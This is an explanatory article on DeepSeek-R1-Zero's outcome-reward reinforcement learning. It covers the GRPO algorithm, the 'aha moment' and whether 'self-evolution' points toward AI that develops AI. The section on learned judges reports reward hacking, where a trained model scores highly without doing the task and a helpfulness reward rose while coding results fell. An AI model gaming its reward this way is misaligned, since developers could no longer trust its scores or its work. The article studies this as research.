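# Self-evolution of reasoning in language models through reinforcement learning, and whether it leads to autonomous AI development

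## What the self-evolution claim says

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large language model. Large language models are programs that produce text one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers had commonly taught such models to work through hard problems by training them on step-by-step solutions written by people. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without those solutions. It gave an existing model questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, had it attempt each one many times, and rewarded the attempts that ended in a correct answer. As training went on, the model wrote longer reasoning, went back over its own steps more often and tried other approaches within a single response. DeepSeek called this the model's "self-evolution".

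The claim first appeared in DeepSeek-AI's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A peer-reviewed account, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), followed in Nature in September. Both also describe DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model for general users, which did learn partly from examples that people had edited. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Elizabeth Gibney reported that Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said almost all the year's reinforcement learning on language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

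DeepSeek's claim about "self-evolution" is much narrower than the term suggests, and the company toned it down between January and September. A system that evolves by itself sounds like one that builds its own successors, and some researchers do present self-evolution as a road to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

### The basic terms

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, which means it had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained on instructions or rewards. It learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). A model's chain of thought is the text it writes to work towards an answer before giving it. Researchers knew well before R1-Zero that models do better on multistep problems when they write a chain of thought,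 and that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" can be enough to produce one.

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. Pan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Slow Thinking-based Reasoning LLMs*, give the textbook version. An agent takes actions in an environment and receives rewards or penalties. Its policy, written π, is the rule that fixes how probable each action is in each situation. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the total reward that the agent can expect:

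J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, an action is the next token, and the situation is the question plus what the model has written so far.

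An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result, so a correct answer reached by luck scores the same as one reached by sound reasoning. This simplifies the formula, because every token before the end gets a reward of zero and the whole attempt gets a single number. If that number is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is 1, then J(π) is the probability that one attempt is correct, averaged over the training questions, and training raises that probability.

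The verifier is a program or rule that decides whether an answer is correct, such as an answer checker or a set of code tests. For mathematics, DeepSeek compared the model's final answer with a reference answer. For programming, it ran the model's code against tests. For science, it used multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model chose the right option. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from the training questions because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also added a format reward, of equal weight, for placing the reasoning between two markers before the answer. The score was therefore not quite a pure outcome reward, because people required the model to include a passage of reasoning, though they set no conditions on its content.

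### From "intelligence" to "capabilities"

DeepSeek ends its account of R1-Zero's self-evolution with its most far-reaching sentence. In the preprint, the sentence follows a description of the "aha moment", a sample from partway through training in which the model breaks off and re-examines its solution. DeepSeek wrote that the moment is a reminder of the potential of reinforcement learning "to unlock new levels of intelligence in artificial systems". The Nature version has "to unlock higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" (large language models) instead. Both versions end with "paving the way for more autonomous and adaptive models in the future".

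The change narrows the claim and makes it easier to test. It is hard to say what would count against a claim about "intelligence in artificial systems", which covers AI in general, whereas "capabilities in LLMs" refers to something tests can measure in one kind of program. Other passages changed in the same way. The preprint opened with language models closing the gap to artificial general intelligence, while the Nature paper opens with reasoning and the tasks that need it. In January the stated aim was to see whether models could develop reasoning "without any supervised data". In September this became "with minimal reliance on human labelling efforts", which is more accurate because a reference answer is also a label.

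In the Nature version, Guo and colleagues still write that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", and they still call the episode an aha moment for themselves as well as for the model. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shares the Nature wording but adds a line on how reinforcement learning can "autonomously enhance" a model's reasoning.

Scientific American reported that the team revised the paper to reduce anthropomorphizing, or describing a program as if it were a person, in response to peer reviewers' comments. The report does not link specific comments to specific changes, so it is only a reasonable guess that the team removed the word "intelligence" for this reason.

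Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the reviewers, argued in an interview for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that people read far too much into the model's humanlike text. Training with an outcome reward reinforces every token in a successful attempt, including dead ends and digressions, so it cannot selectively encourage good reasoning. Kambhampati therefore finds it "strange" to conclude from such training that the system has learned something about the process. A passage that reads like careful checking may help the model reach the answer without being a record of how it got there. This objection doesn't affect DeepSeek's test scores, but it does apply to "self-evolution" as a description of what produced them.

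In both versions, the model is autonomous only in finding its own way from question to answer on problems that somebody else has set. R1-Zero did not choose what to study, write its own reward or alter the algorithm that trained it, and neither version says that the model develops AI. The "more autonomous and adaptive models" are a future prospect, and no experiment in either paper tests whether they will arrive. The boldest forecast in the Nature paper is that machines with this kind of training "are poised to surpass human capabilities in these domains", meaning those where a verifier can evaluate the work. Guo and colleagues do not discuss whether building AI is such a domain, but they do report a related difficulty. Checking software-engineering work took so long that they had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to it, so R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's previous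 model.

### What other researchers mean by the word

Before DeepSeek used the term "self-evolution", *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had collected dozens of methods under it and fitted them to a four-phase cycle. First, a model acquires experience by taking on tasks, producing solutions and receiving feedback. Second, it refines that experience, for instance by discarding wrong solutions. The third phase updates either the model's parameters or only the text in its context. The fourth evaluates the model, and the result sets the objective for the next round. Each objective pairs an ability, such as reasoning, with a direction, such as higher accuracy.

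This description covers nearly any repeated cycle of generating, judging and training, including cycles in which people do much of the judging or write most of the tasks. Tao and colleagues also describe the goals inconsistently. They call the objectives "predefined", but a few lines later they describe a model that sets its own goals without human intervention. R1-Zero's objective was predefined. DeepSeek fixed it once, and no evaluation during training led the model to choose another.

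Pan and colleagues use the term more modestly. They list "self-evolution strategies" beside policy networks and reward models, as one part of the iterative improvement that reinforcement learning produces. DeepSeek's usage differs slightly from that of both surveys, which use the term for a method. In the Nature paper, self-evolution mostly refers to a change the researchers observed in the model's output: responses grew longer, reflection became more frequent, and the word "wait" suddenly appeared more often. Evidence of that change does not necessarily show what the method might achieve if someone kept running it.

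The method has well-known forerunners. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games and only the rules to determine the winner. In STaR (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, a language model wrote out reasoning for questions with known answers, then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

The larger hopes for self-evolution draw particularly on AlphaZero. Tao and colleagues take its success without labelled data as a sign that language models too could reach superhuman performance without intensive human supervision, and they say that self-evolution could scale models "towards superintelligence". The abstract of the 2025 paper on R-Zero, a method in which a model writes its own training questions, also describes a path toward "super-intelligence". The analogy with AlphaZero is weak because the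 rules of Go automatically determine the result of every game, while most of what people ask of language models has no comparable automatic check.

### Four claims in one word

People who say that a model evolves by itself may be asserting any of four things, and they need different evidence.

The most modest reading of the claim is that nobody taught the model to reflect. In that sense it is true by construction. R1-Zero was trained on no worked examples after its base training, and the reward gave no credit for reflection itself. DeepSeek also left any request to reflect out of the model's instructions, to see what would develop. But the base model had been trained on a large part of the web, and DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that this text included "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", along with many answers generated by OpenAI's models and posted by other people.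 The model may therefore have been able to reflect before reinforcement learning began, which can only be checked by examining the base model.

A stronger claim is that the ability is new, so the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not. In their Nature paper, Guo and colleagues start from the hypothesis that unrestricted reinforcement learning would favour "the emergence of new reasoning capabilities", but they conclude that base models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" that needs to be unlocked. Kambhampati's view is close to that conclusion. He says that if the right answer is already among the base model's fifteen or so most likely guesses, training moves it to the top, and if all the guesses are wrong, there is no reward and nothing to learn from. On that account, training makes the model reliable at what it could already do occasionally,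 which would still be valuable but would suggest a limit to how far such training can improve it.

Another claim is that the loop can run without human data. R1-Zero did not show this, because its questions and reference answers came from outside the model throughout. The preprint's phrase "without any supervised data" can suggest otherwise, but in context it means that the model trained on no worked solutions. R1-Zero did not test whether a model can also supply the questions and reference answers itself and keep improving when it does.

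The largest claim, which DeepSeek does not make, is that the loop leads to AI that develops AI. Readers arrive at it by connecting "more autonomous" models with discussions of superintelligence elsewhere in the literature.

None of these claims implies the next. A model could pick up untaught habits that don't help it solve any new problems. A training loop could run on questions the model generates without improving the model. AI that develops AI also doesn't require self-evolution, because a system might become a good AI engineer by training on code and research papers that people wrote. Evidence for one claim should therefore raise confidence in the others only to the extent that someone can explain how they connect.

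### What people still supply

Self-evolution is a matter of degree, which depends on what people still have to provide. These inputs can be roughly ranked, from example solutions for the model to imitate at the bottom to the decision about what is worth building at the top. The ranking is not strict, because a method can do without one input and still need those below it.

| Input | What it consists of | In R1-Zero's training |
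|---|---|---|
| Worked reasoning | Step-by-step solutions to imitate | Left out |
| Answers | The correct result for each question, or tests that a correct program passes | Came with the questions |
| Questions | The problems to attempt | DeepSeek collected them; software generated some of the logic puzzles |
| Verifier | The rule or program that scores an attempt | DeepSeek wrote it |
| Training recipe | Base model, algorithm, settings, computing power | DeepSeek chose it |
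| Research goals | What to improve, and what counts as success | DeepSeek set them |

R1-Zero removed only human-written worked reasoning from training. This mattered because worked solutions are expensive to write and because, DeepSeek argues, imitating people limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding approaches that people would not take. DeepSeek adds in the supplement that solutions written by people often skip the reflection and checking that a model would need to learn.

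The other inputs were substantial. DeepSeek's pool of reasoning problems for reinforcement learning held about 26,000 in mathematics, from regional contests up to international olympiads, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus 8,000 real software bugs to fix. A program had to be able to mark every problem. Someone also has to provide the three things that Guo and colleagues conclude are now the key to unlocking a base model's potential, in place of large-scale human annotation: hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power.

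R1-Zero's reinforcement learning included no examples of worked reasoning, although its base model had already read some. DeepSeek did use such examples to train R1, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Annotators rewrote samples of that reasoning in a natural, conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 learned from thousands of these examples before its own reinforcement learning began. In the supplement, DeepSeek warns that the vivid first-person reasoning users see in R1 therefore mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence. DeepSeek gave no such warning about R1-Zero.

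## How a model is trained on outcomes alone

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by repeating a short cycle of trial, marking and adjustment more than ten thousand times. Each adjustment changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. DeepSeek made these adjustments with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in 2024 while working on an earlier mathematics model. GRPO evaluates each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same question.

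### One training step

Each training step uses 32 questions. Software first inserts each question into the same template, a few lines of text that describe a conversation between a user and an assistant. In the conversation, the assistant thinks the problem through and then answers, with one pair of markers around the reasoning and another around the answer. A base model only continues text, so the template is needed to make an attempt at a solution the natural continuation.

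The model then writes 16 attempts at each question. It draws every token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ, and some may reach the right answer while others fail.

Next, the verifiers score the attempts. In mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where the verifier can find it by rule. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and the format reward is added to this score.

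GRPO converts the scores into "advantages", which measure how much better or worse each attempt did than the others at the same question. To update the model, the training software then works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of every token in every attempt. It shifts all the parameters slightly, making the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. Each step makes one such shift, based on all 512 attempts.

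### The GRPO objective

The update raises the value of this formula:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) · Σᵢ ( min( ρᵢ·Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·Dᵢ ) ]

Three of its parts need formulas of their own:

ρᵢ = πθ(oᵢ|q) / πold(oᵢ|q)

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Dᵢ = xᵢ − log xᵢ − 1, where xᵢ = πref(oᵢ|q) / πθ(oᵢ|q)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in R1-Zero's training |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The parameters of the model in training | |
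| q | A question from the training set | 32 per step |
| G | The number of attempts at each question | 16 |
| oᵢ | The i-th attempt, meaning all the text the model writes in reply | |
| rᵢ | The score of that attempt | Accuracy plus format |
| πθ | The probability of an attempt under the current model | |
| πold | Its probability under the version that wrote it | New version every 16 steps |
| πref | Its probability under a reference version | New version every 400 steps |
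| ε | The distance ρᵢ can move from 1 before clipping starts | 10 in R1's later training |
| β | The weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference | 0.001 |

E is the average over questions and attempts, Σᵢ is the sum over the G attempts, std is the standard deviation, and log is the natural logarithm.

The ratio ρᵢ measures how much the probability of an attempt has changed since the model wrote it. If ρᵢ is 1.5, the current model would write that attempt with one and a half times the original probability. The ratio starts at 1 and can change because DeepSeek generated attempts in rounds of 8,192 and split each round into 16 batches, with one update per batch. By the last batch, the model had been updated 15 times since it wrote the attempts.

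The clip function holds the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2 and the attempt was good, training stops reinforcing the attempt once the model has become 1.2 times as likely to write it, because further increases add nothing to J. If the attempt was bad, training stops discouraging it once the ratio has dropped to 0.8. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, so training can still correct an update that has gone the wrong way, for example by making a good attempt less likely.

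DeepSeek used a much looser limit, setting ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement-learning stage. The lower bound is then −9, but a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping affects only good attempts that have become more than 11 times as likely. Guo and colleagues explain that a low limit discards the learning signal from many tokens and worsens the model, while a high one can make training unstable.

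Dᵢ estimates how far the current model has drifted from the reference version. It is zero when both give the attempt the same probability and positive otherwise. If the current model is twice as likely as the reference to produce the attempt, Dᵢ is about 0.19, and multiplying by β gives a penalty of about 0.0002. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained sudden changes but didn't tie the model to its starting point.

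### A worked example

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct and all 16 follow the required format. The format reward then adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean, so the calculation only needs to count 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The four positive advantages add up to 6.93 and the twelve negative ones to −6.93.

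| Correct attempts out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. When all 16 attempts at a question are correct, or all 16 are wrong, no attempt differs from the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The format reward is a partial exception, because attempts that all fail can still differ in layout, in which case the model learns only the layout.

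Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, points out that this makes it very hard to attribute success to particular tokens. A wrong attempt can contain a page of correct algebra and a mistake only in the last line, yet every token in it gets an advantage of −0.58.

The model can still learn because the pushes add up across attempts. In the example, a phrase that occurs once in each of the 16 attempts gets pushes that sum to zero, though their effects cancel only roughly because each also depends on the surrounding text. A phrase that occurs once in each of the four correct attempts and in only four of the wrong ones gets 6.93 − 2.31 = +4.62. GRPO therefore reinforces whatever tends to accompany correct answers, whether or not it helps the model find them. This is the basis of Kambhampati's objection to reading the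 model's text as evidence of a learned procedure.

### Why compare attempts with each other

Training needs a baseline because a score of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network called a value model, which predicts the reward an unfinished response will eventually earn. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it greatly increases the memory and computation required.

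The prediction is also hard to make from a partial response. Guo and colleagues note that a model with a long chain of thought may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO avoids the prediction by generating several complete attempts and using their average score instead.

The two algorithms also penalize drift from the reference model differently. PPO usually subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, and these penalties add up, so a longer response tends to receive a larger total penalty even if nobody intended to discourage length. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective.

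The evidence that GRPO learns better than PPO is weaker than the practical case for using it. DeepSeek compared the two on mathematics problems using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting, but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. This suggests that R1-Zero's results don't depend on GRPO, and that GRPO's main benefit was to make a very large run cheaper and simpler.

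### The R1-Zero run

Training lasted 10,400 steps, and the model wrote 512 responses at each step, or about 5.3 million in total. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Guo and colleagues put the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers only the reinforcement learning, not the training of the base model or the preparatory experiments on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

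The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number. R1-Zero's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek had the model answer each question 16 times and took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%.

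A few details affect how far the AIME figure can be trusted. DeepSeek took its mathematics training questions only from competitions held before 2023, and it removed training texts that shared a sequence of ten consecutive words or tokens with a test question. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases. They also used AIME as their main validation set during early development, so some choices about the recipe may have favoured that exam. R1 later solved 75% of the 2025 AIME problems, which appeared after its training. That result eases both concerns, though it comes from R1 and not R1-Zero.

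The gains were uneven. R1-Zero scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 59.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the conventional chat model built from the same base. But on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a length limit, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, below the base model's 58.6%. On Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, it scored 12.2% against V3's 49.6%. The model improved most on the kinds of tasks its verifiers could grade, and at least one ability that the reward did not measure got worse.

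### What people supplied to the run

The base model mattered most. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues report that neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and that both became repetitive as their responses lengthened. The method worked only when DeepSeek switched to models of 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues advise other researchers to start with a sufficiently large and capable model.

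DeepSeek's pool of reasoning problems contains roughly 80,000 questions. Chemistry makes up almost half of the science questions and physics about a sixth. This pool may not match the set that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, however. That training run used 32 questions in each of 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in total, counting repeats. Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The figures may describe different versions of the collection.

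Building the checkers also took work, especially for code. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites to prepare R1, but the official tests were not public. It had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests, then checked those tests against programs people had already submitted. It discarded any test that a known correct program failed, and kept those that exposed known incorrect ones. These submissions made the tests reliable even though a model had written them.

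People made the decisions that governed the run. They wrote the template, chose the number of attempts and the size of each update, limited responses to 32,768 tokens (doubling the limit at step 8,200), and decided when to stop.

### Why DeepSeek used no learned judge for reasoning

Rules can score only some kinds of work. An alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from examples to score responses. DeepSeek chose not to use one for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks, either for final answers or for individual steps. Guo and colleagues explain that reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale training, in which the model being trained finds ways to score highly without doing the task well. Retraining the reward model to close each loophole takes more computing power and complicates the whole process.

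Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) offer an explanation in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* for why the problem gets worse as training continues. A reward model is trained on a limited set of texts. The model in training gradually starts to produce kinds of response that are not in that set, so the reward model's scores become extrapolations. Even a slight change of wording creates an unfamiliar input, which helps explain why scores can vary widely between near-identical answers.

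DeepSeek saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness. In an experiment that Guo and colleagues describe in the supplement, the reward kept rising over several hundred training steps while the trained model's results on programming problems fell.

Judging each step of the reasoning could in principle solve the problem of giving every token the same credit. DeepSeek tried this but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling would not scale. DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, in which the model builds its answer piece by piece, guided by a value model. Text allows vastly more continuations than chess allows moves, and DeepSeek could not train a value model accurate enough to keep improving the results. Guo and colleagues caution that these failures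 do not prove either method unworkable.

Despite their objection to using a model as a judge, they found it robust to have a language model compare a response with a known reference answer, at least when the answer is a phrase or a sentence. The judge then only has to recognize whether the two agree, rather than decide for itself what is good.

### How DeepSeek turned R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read, and the model was also poor at ordinary tasks such as writing, for which no rule could supply a reward. DeepSeek therefore did not train R1 on outcomes alone. It built R1 in four stages, each of which produced a version it could test.

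DeepSeek began by training the base model on the thousands of edited reasoning examples described earlier. These examples came from R1-Zero's responses, which DeepSeek filtered for correct answers and readable layout. Guo and colleagues say the motive was mainly to make the product more pleasant to use. This training produced an intermediate version called Dev1.

DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning much as it had to R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, to produce Dev2. For the third stage, it had a model from this training answer each question in a large set several times and kept only the correct responses, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other tasks, and trained the base model on the combined set to produce Dev3.

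In the last stage, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to both reasoning problems and general requests. It still scored answers to the reasoning problems with rules, but it scored responses to general requests with reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3 had compared, and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. To reduce the risk of reward hacking, DeepSeek used rewards from these models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

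| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of general answers), % | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing), % | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| Codeforces (contest programming), rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
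| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad), % | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science), % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

Training on the edited examples made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by almost 19 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the example set. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then recovered most of the lost points and hardly changed the score on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. The model's general answers improved most in the final stage, which introduced preference rewards, while its math scores barely changed.

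R1 never regained R1-Zero's scores on the Chinese olympiad or on graduate science. This fits DeepSeek's suspicion that imitating human-style reasoning can hold a model back, but doesn't prove it, because the two models' data and rewards also differed. R1 scored far higher than R1-Zero in contest programming and code editing.

R1's outputs were also useful for training other models. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, the model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size that instead went through more than 10,000 steps of R1-Zero-style training scored 47.0%. Smaller models therefore learned better by copying a strong reasoner than by discovering reasoning through trial and error, but copying requires a strong reasoner that has already been trained.

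### How the recipe has changed by 2026

Several of the best-known adjustments to GRPO concern the standard deviation in the advantage formula. A 2026 paper makes this connection in its title, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, while Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, omits the division. DAPO, an open-source training system also from 2025, replaces questions whose standard deviation is zero, so that every question in a batch provides a training signal.

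The division affects how much each question counts. With it, a question the model solves once in 16 attempts exerts about half the total push of one it solves eight times. Without it, the figure is about a quarter. GRPO's formula thus gives relatively more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

A bigger change is that developers now train models as agents, which work on a task over many turns by running code, calling tools and reading the results. R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as "rapidly becoming the standard" for this training. The advantage formula stays the same, but each attempt, oᵢ, becomes a whole sequence of actions and results, and a single score at the end may have to cover hours of work.

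*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), a technical report by DeepSeek, describes one current training process in detail. The company trains the model first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. In a final stage called on-policy distillation, the model writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities of more than 40 stronger teacher models that specialize in different areas. DeepSeek introduces no new algorithm for any of these stages and attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of tasks.

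Each task now consists of a problem, an environment to work in and a way to check the result. For programming tasks, DeepSeek starts from public code repositories and recorded sessions of its employees and partners using coding agents. One AI agent chooses a starting point and designs the task, another builds the environment and the tests, and several more attempt the task. An inspecting agent then looks for errors, mismatched tests and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes them. DeepSeek also uses reinforcement learning to make its model better at constructing tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws, but says this ability is far from perfect.

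Long tasks also disrupt the training cycle that R1-Zero followed, because chips sit idle if every update waits for the slowest attempt. DeepSeek now interrupts unfinished attempts, updates the model and lets the new version continue where the old one stopped. The system can discard some short attempts, which would otherwise dominate the early batches. It also ignores tokens generated by versions of the model that are too old. This lets DeepSeek apply large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering, which it had found too slow to do when training R1.

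The reward now also depends on the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek includes an effort level from 1 to 100 in the model's instructions and subtracts a penalty for each reasoning token, up to a cap. The penalty shrinks exponentially as the effort level rises. GRPO compares only attempts at the same question and effort level, so among correct attempts at low effort, the shorter ones have a higher advantage. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increases the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and uses about two and a half times as many tokens.

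V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software-engineering agents, while its predecessor V4-Flash scored 54.4%. It is unclear how much of that gain came from the new tasks, because the newer model also has a different design, better base training and almost twice as many parameters in its main network.

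## Testing whether training produced the reasoning behaviour

R1-Zero reflected more as training went on, and DeepSeek credits the training. The same pattern could appear if the engineers changed a setting partway through, if the base model already reflected, or if the algorithm lengthened answers as a side effect. Test scores can also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a poor starting prompt or test questions that the model has memorized. Researchers began checking these possibilities within weeks of DeepSeek's preprint, mostly on models about a hundredth of R1-Zero's size.

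### The "aha moment"

The phrase "aha moment" comes from a sample of R1-Zero's output partway through training. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", goes back to the original equation and starts squaring again. Guo and colleagues end the excerpt there, so the part of the second attempt it shows only repeats the opening steps of the first.

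One sample proves little, and DeepSeek's better evidence is a word count. Three people each suggested words that signal reflection, then merged their suggestions into a list of ten. The list includes "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", along with common words such as "but" and "however". Guo and colleagues report in the supplement that the count of these words rose 5- to 7-fold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In the main text, they define the aha moment by this sudden increase and write that the moment "clearly shows the self-evolution process".

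The 5- to 7-fold rise in reflective words is less striking when response length is taken into account, because longer responses have more room for such words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran both DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206, so both became about eight times as long. DeepSeek reports raw counts and mentions no adjustment for length. If its responses grew in a similar proportion, reflective words became slightly less frequent relative to the length of the text.

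Length alone can't account for "wait", which went from almost nothing to frequent use. But the timing of that change raises a different problem.

### The length limit at step 8,200

DeepSeek capped each response at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 after that. In their methods section, Guo and colleagues write that "as a result" the model's performance and response length both jumped at that step. In their main text, however, they write that the growth in thinking time was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". Both statements can be true only if the second refers to the gradual growth and not to the jump, but the main text doesn't make that distinction or mention the new limit.

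Raising the limit gave the model more room, and it probably also made training less likely to discourage reconsidering. An attempt that hits the limit never reaches a final answer, so it gets no credit for accuracy. Before step 8,200, a model that stopped to reconsider late in a long solution could run out of space, and training would then discourage every token in the attempt, including "wait". With twice the space, some of those attempts could finish and be rewarded. This is inferred from how the scoring works, because DeepSeek does not say how many attempts hit the limit.

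The spike in "wait" can't count as evidence of a spontaneous change, because the engineers changed the length limit at about the same time. But the timing doesn't establish that the new limit caused the spike. The spike is dated only to "after step 8,000", so it may have begun before the limit changed at step 8,200, in which case the new limit can't be the reason. The new limit also can't explain why responses grew longer and reflective words became more common earlier in the run, before it was introduced. DeepSeek's phrase "intrinsic adaptation" is still a fair description of those first 8,000 steps, as long as it means adaptation to a reward that people designed.

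In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for a sudden "aha moment" in a smaller run with fixed settings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on fewer than 5,000 computer-generated puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The average response grew almost linearly from 500 to 2,000 tokens over the first 1,000 steps. They also tracked words such as "check", "verify" and "yet" for 1,800 steps and found that their use grew steadily, without jumps. Some reflection and checking was visible by step 10, so early that training can hardly have created it. They conclude that there is probably no sudden aha moment.

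Their run differs from DeepSeek's in several relevant ways. The model had already learned to follow instructions, which makes early reflection less surprising, although the base version produced nearly identical training curves. They also used a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Reflective language can evidently increase smoothly when the settings stay the same, but it might behave differently in a model almost a hundred times as large.

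### Counting words and finding reflection

The word "wait" is a poor marker of reflection. Liu and colleagues left it and "try again" out of their search because both often appear in rambling or off-topic text. They searched for fifteen more specific phrases, such as "re-examine" and "double-check", but still got false matches. One was a plan to increase a number k "and check again", which is just the next step of a search. They therefore had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the responses too. It made different mistakes, such as labelling a response as reflective for trying 496 and then 492 in a question about multiples. Liu and colleagues counted a case only when both methods agreed.

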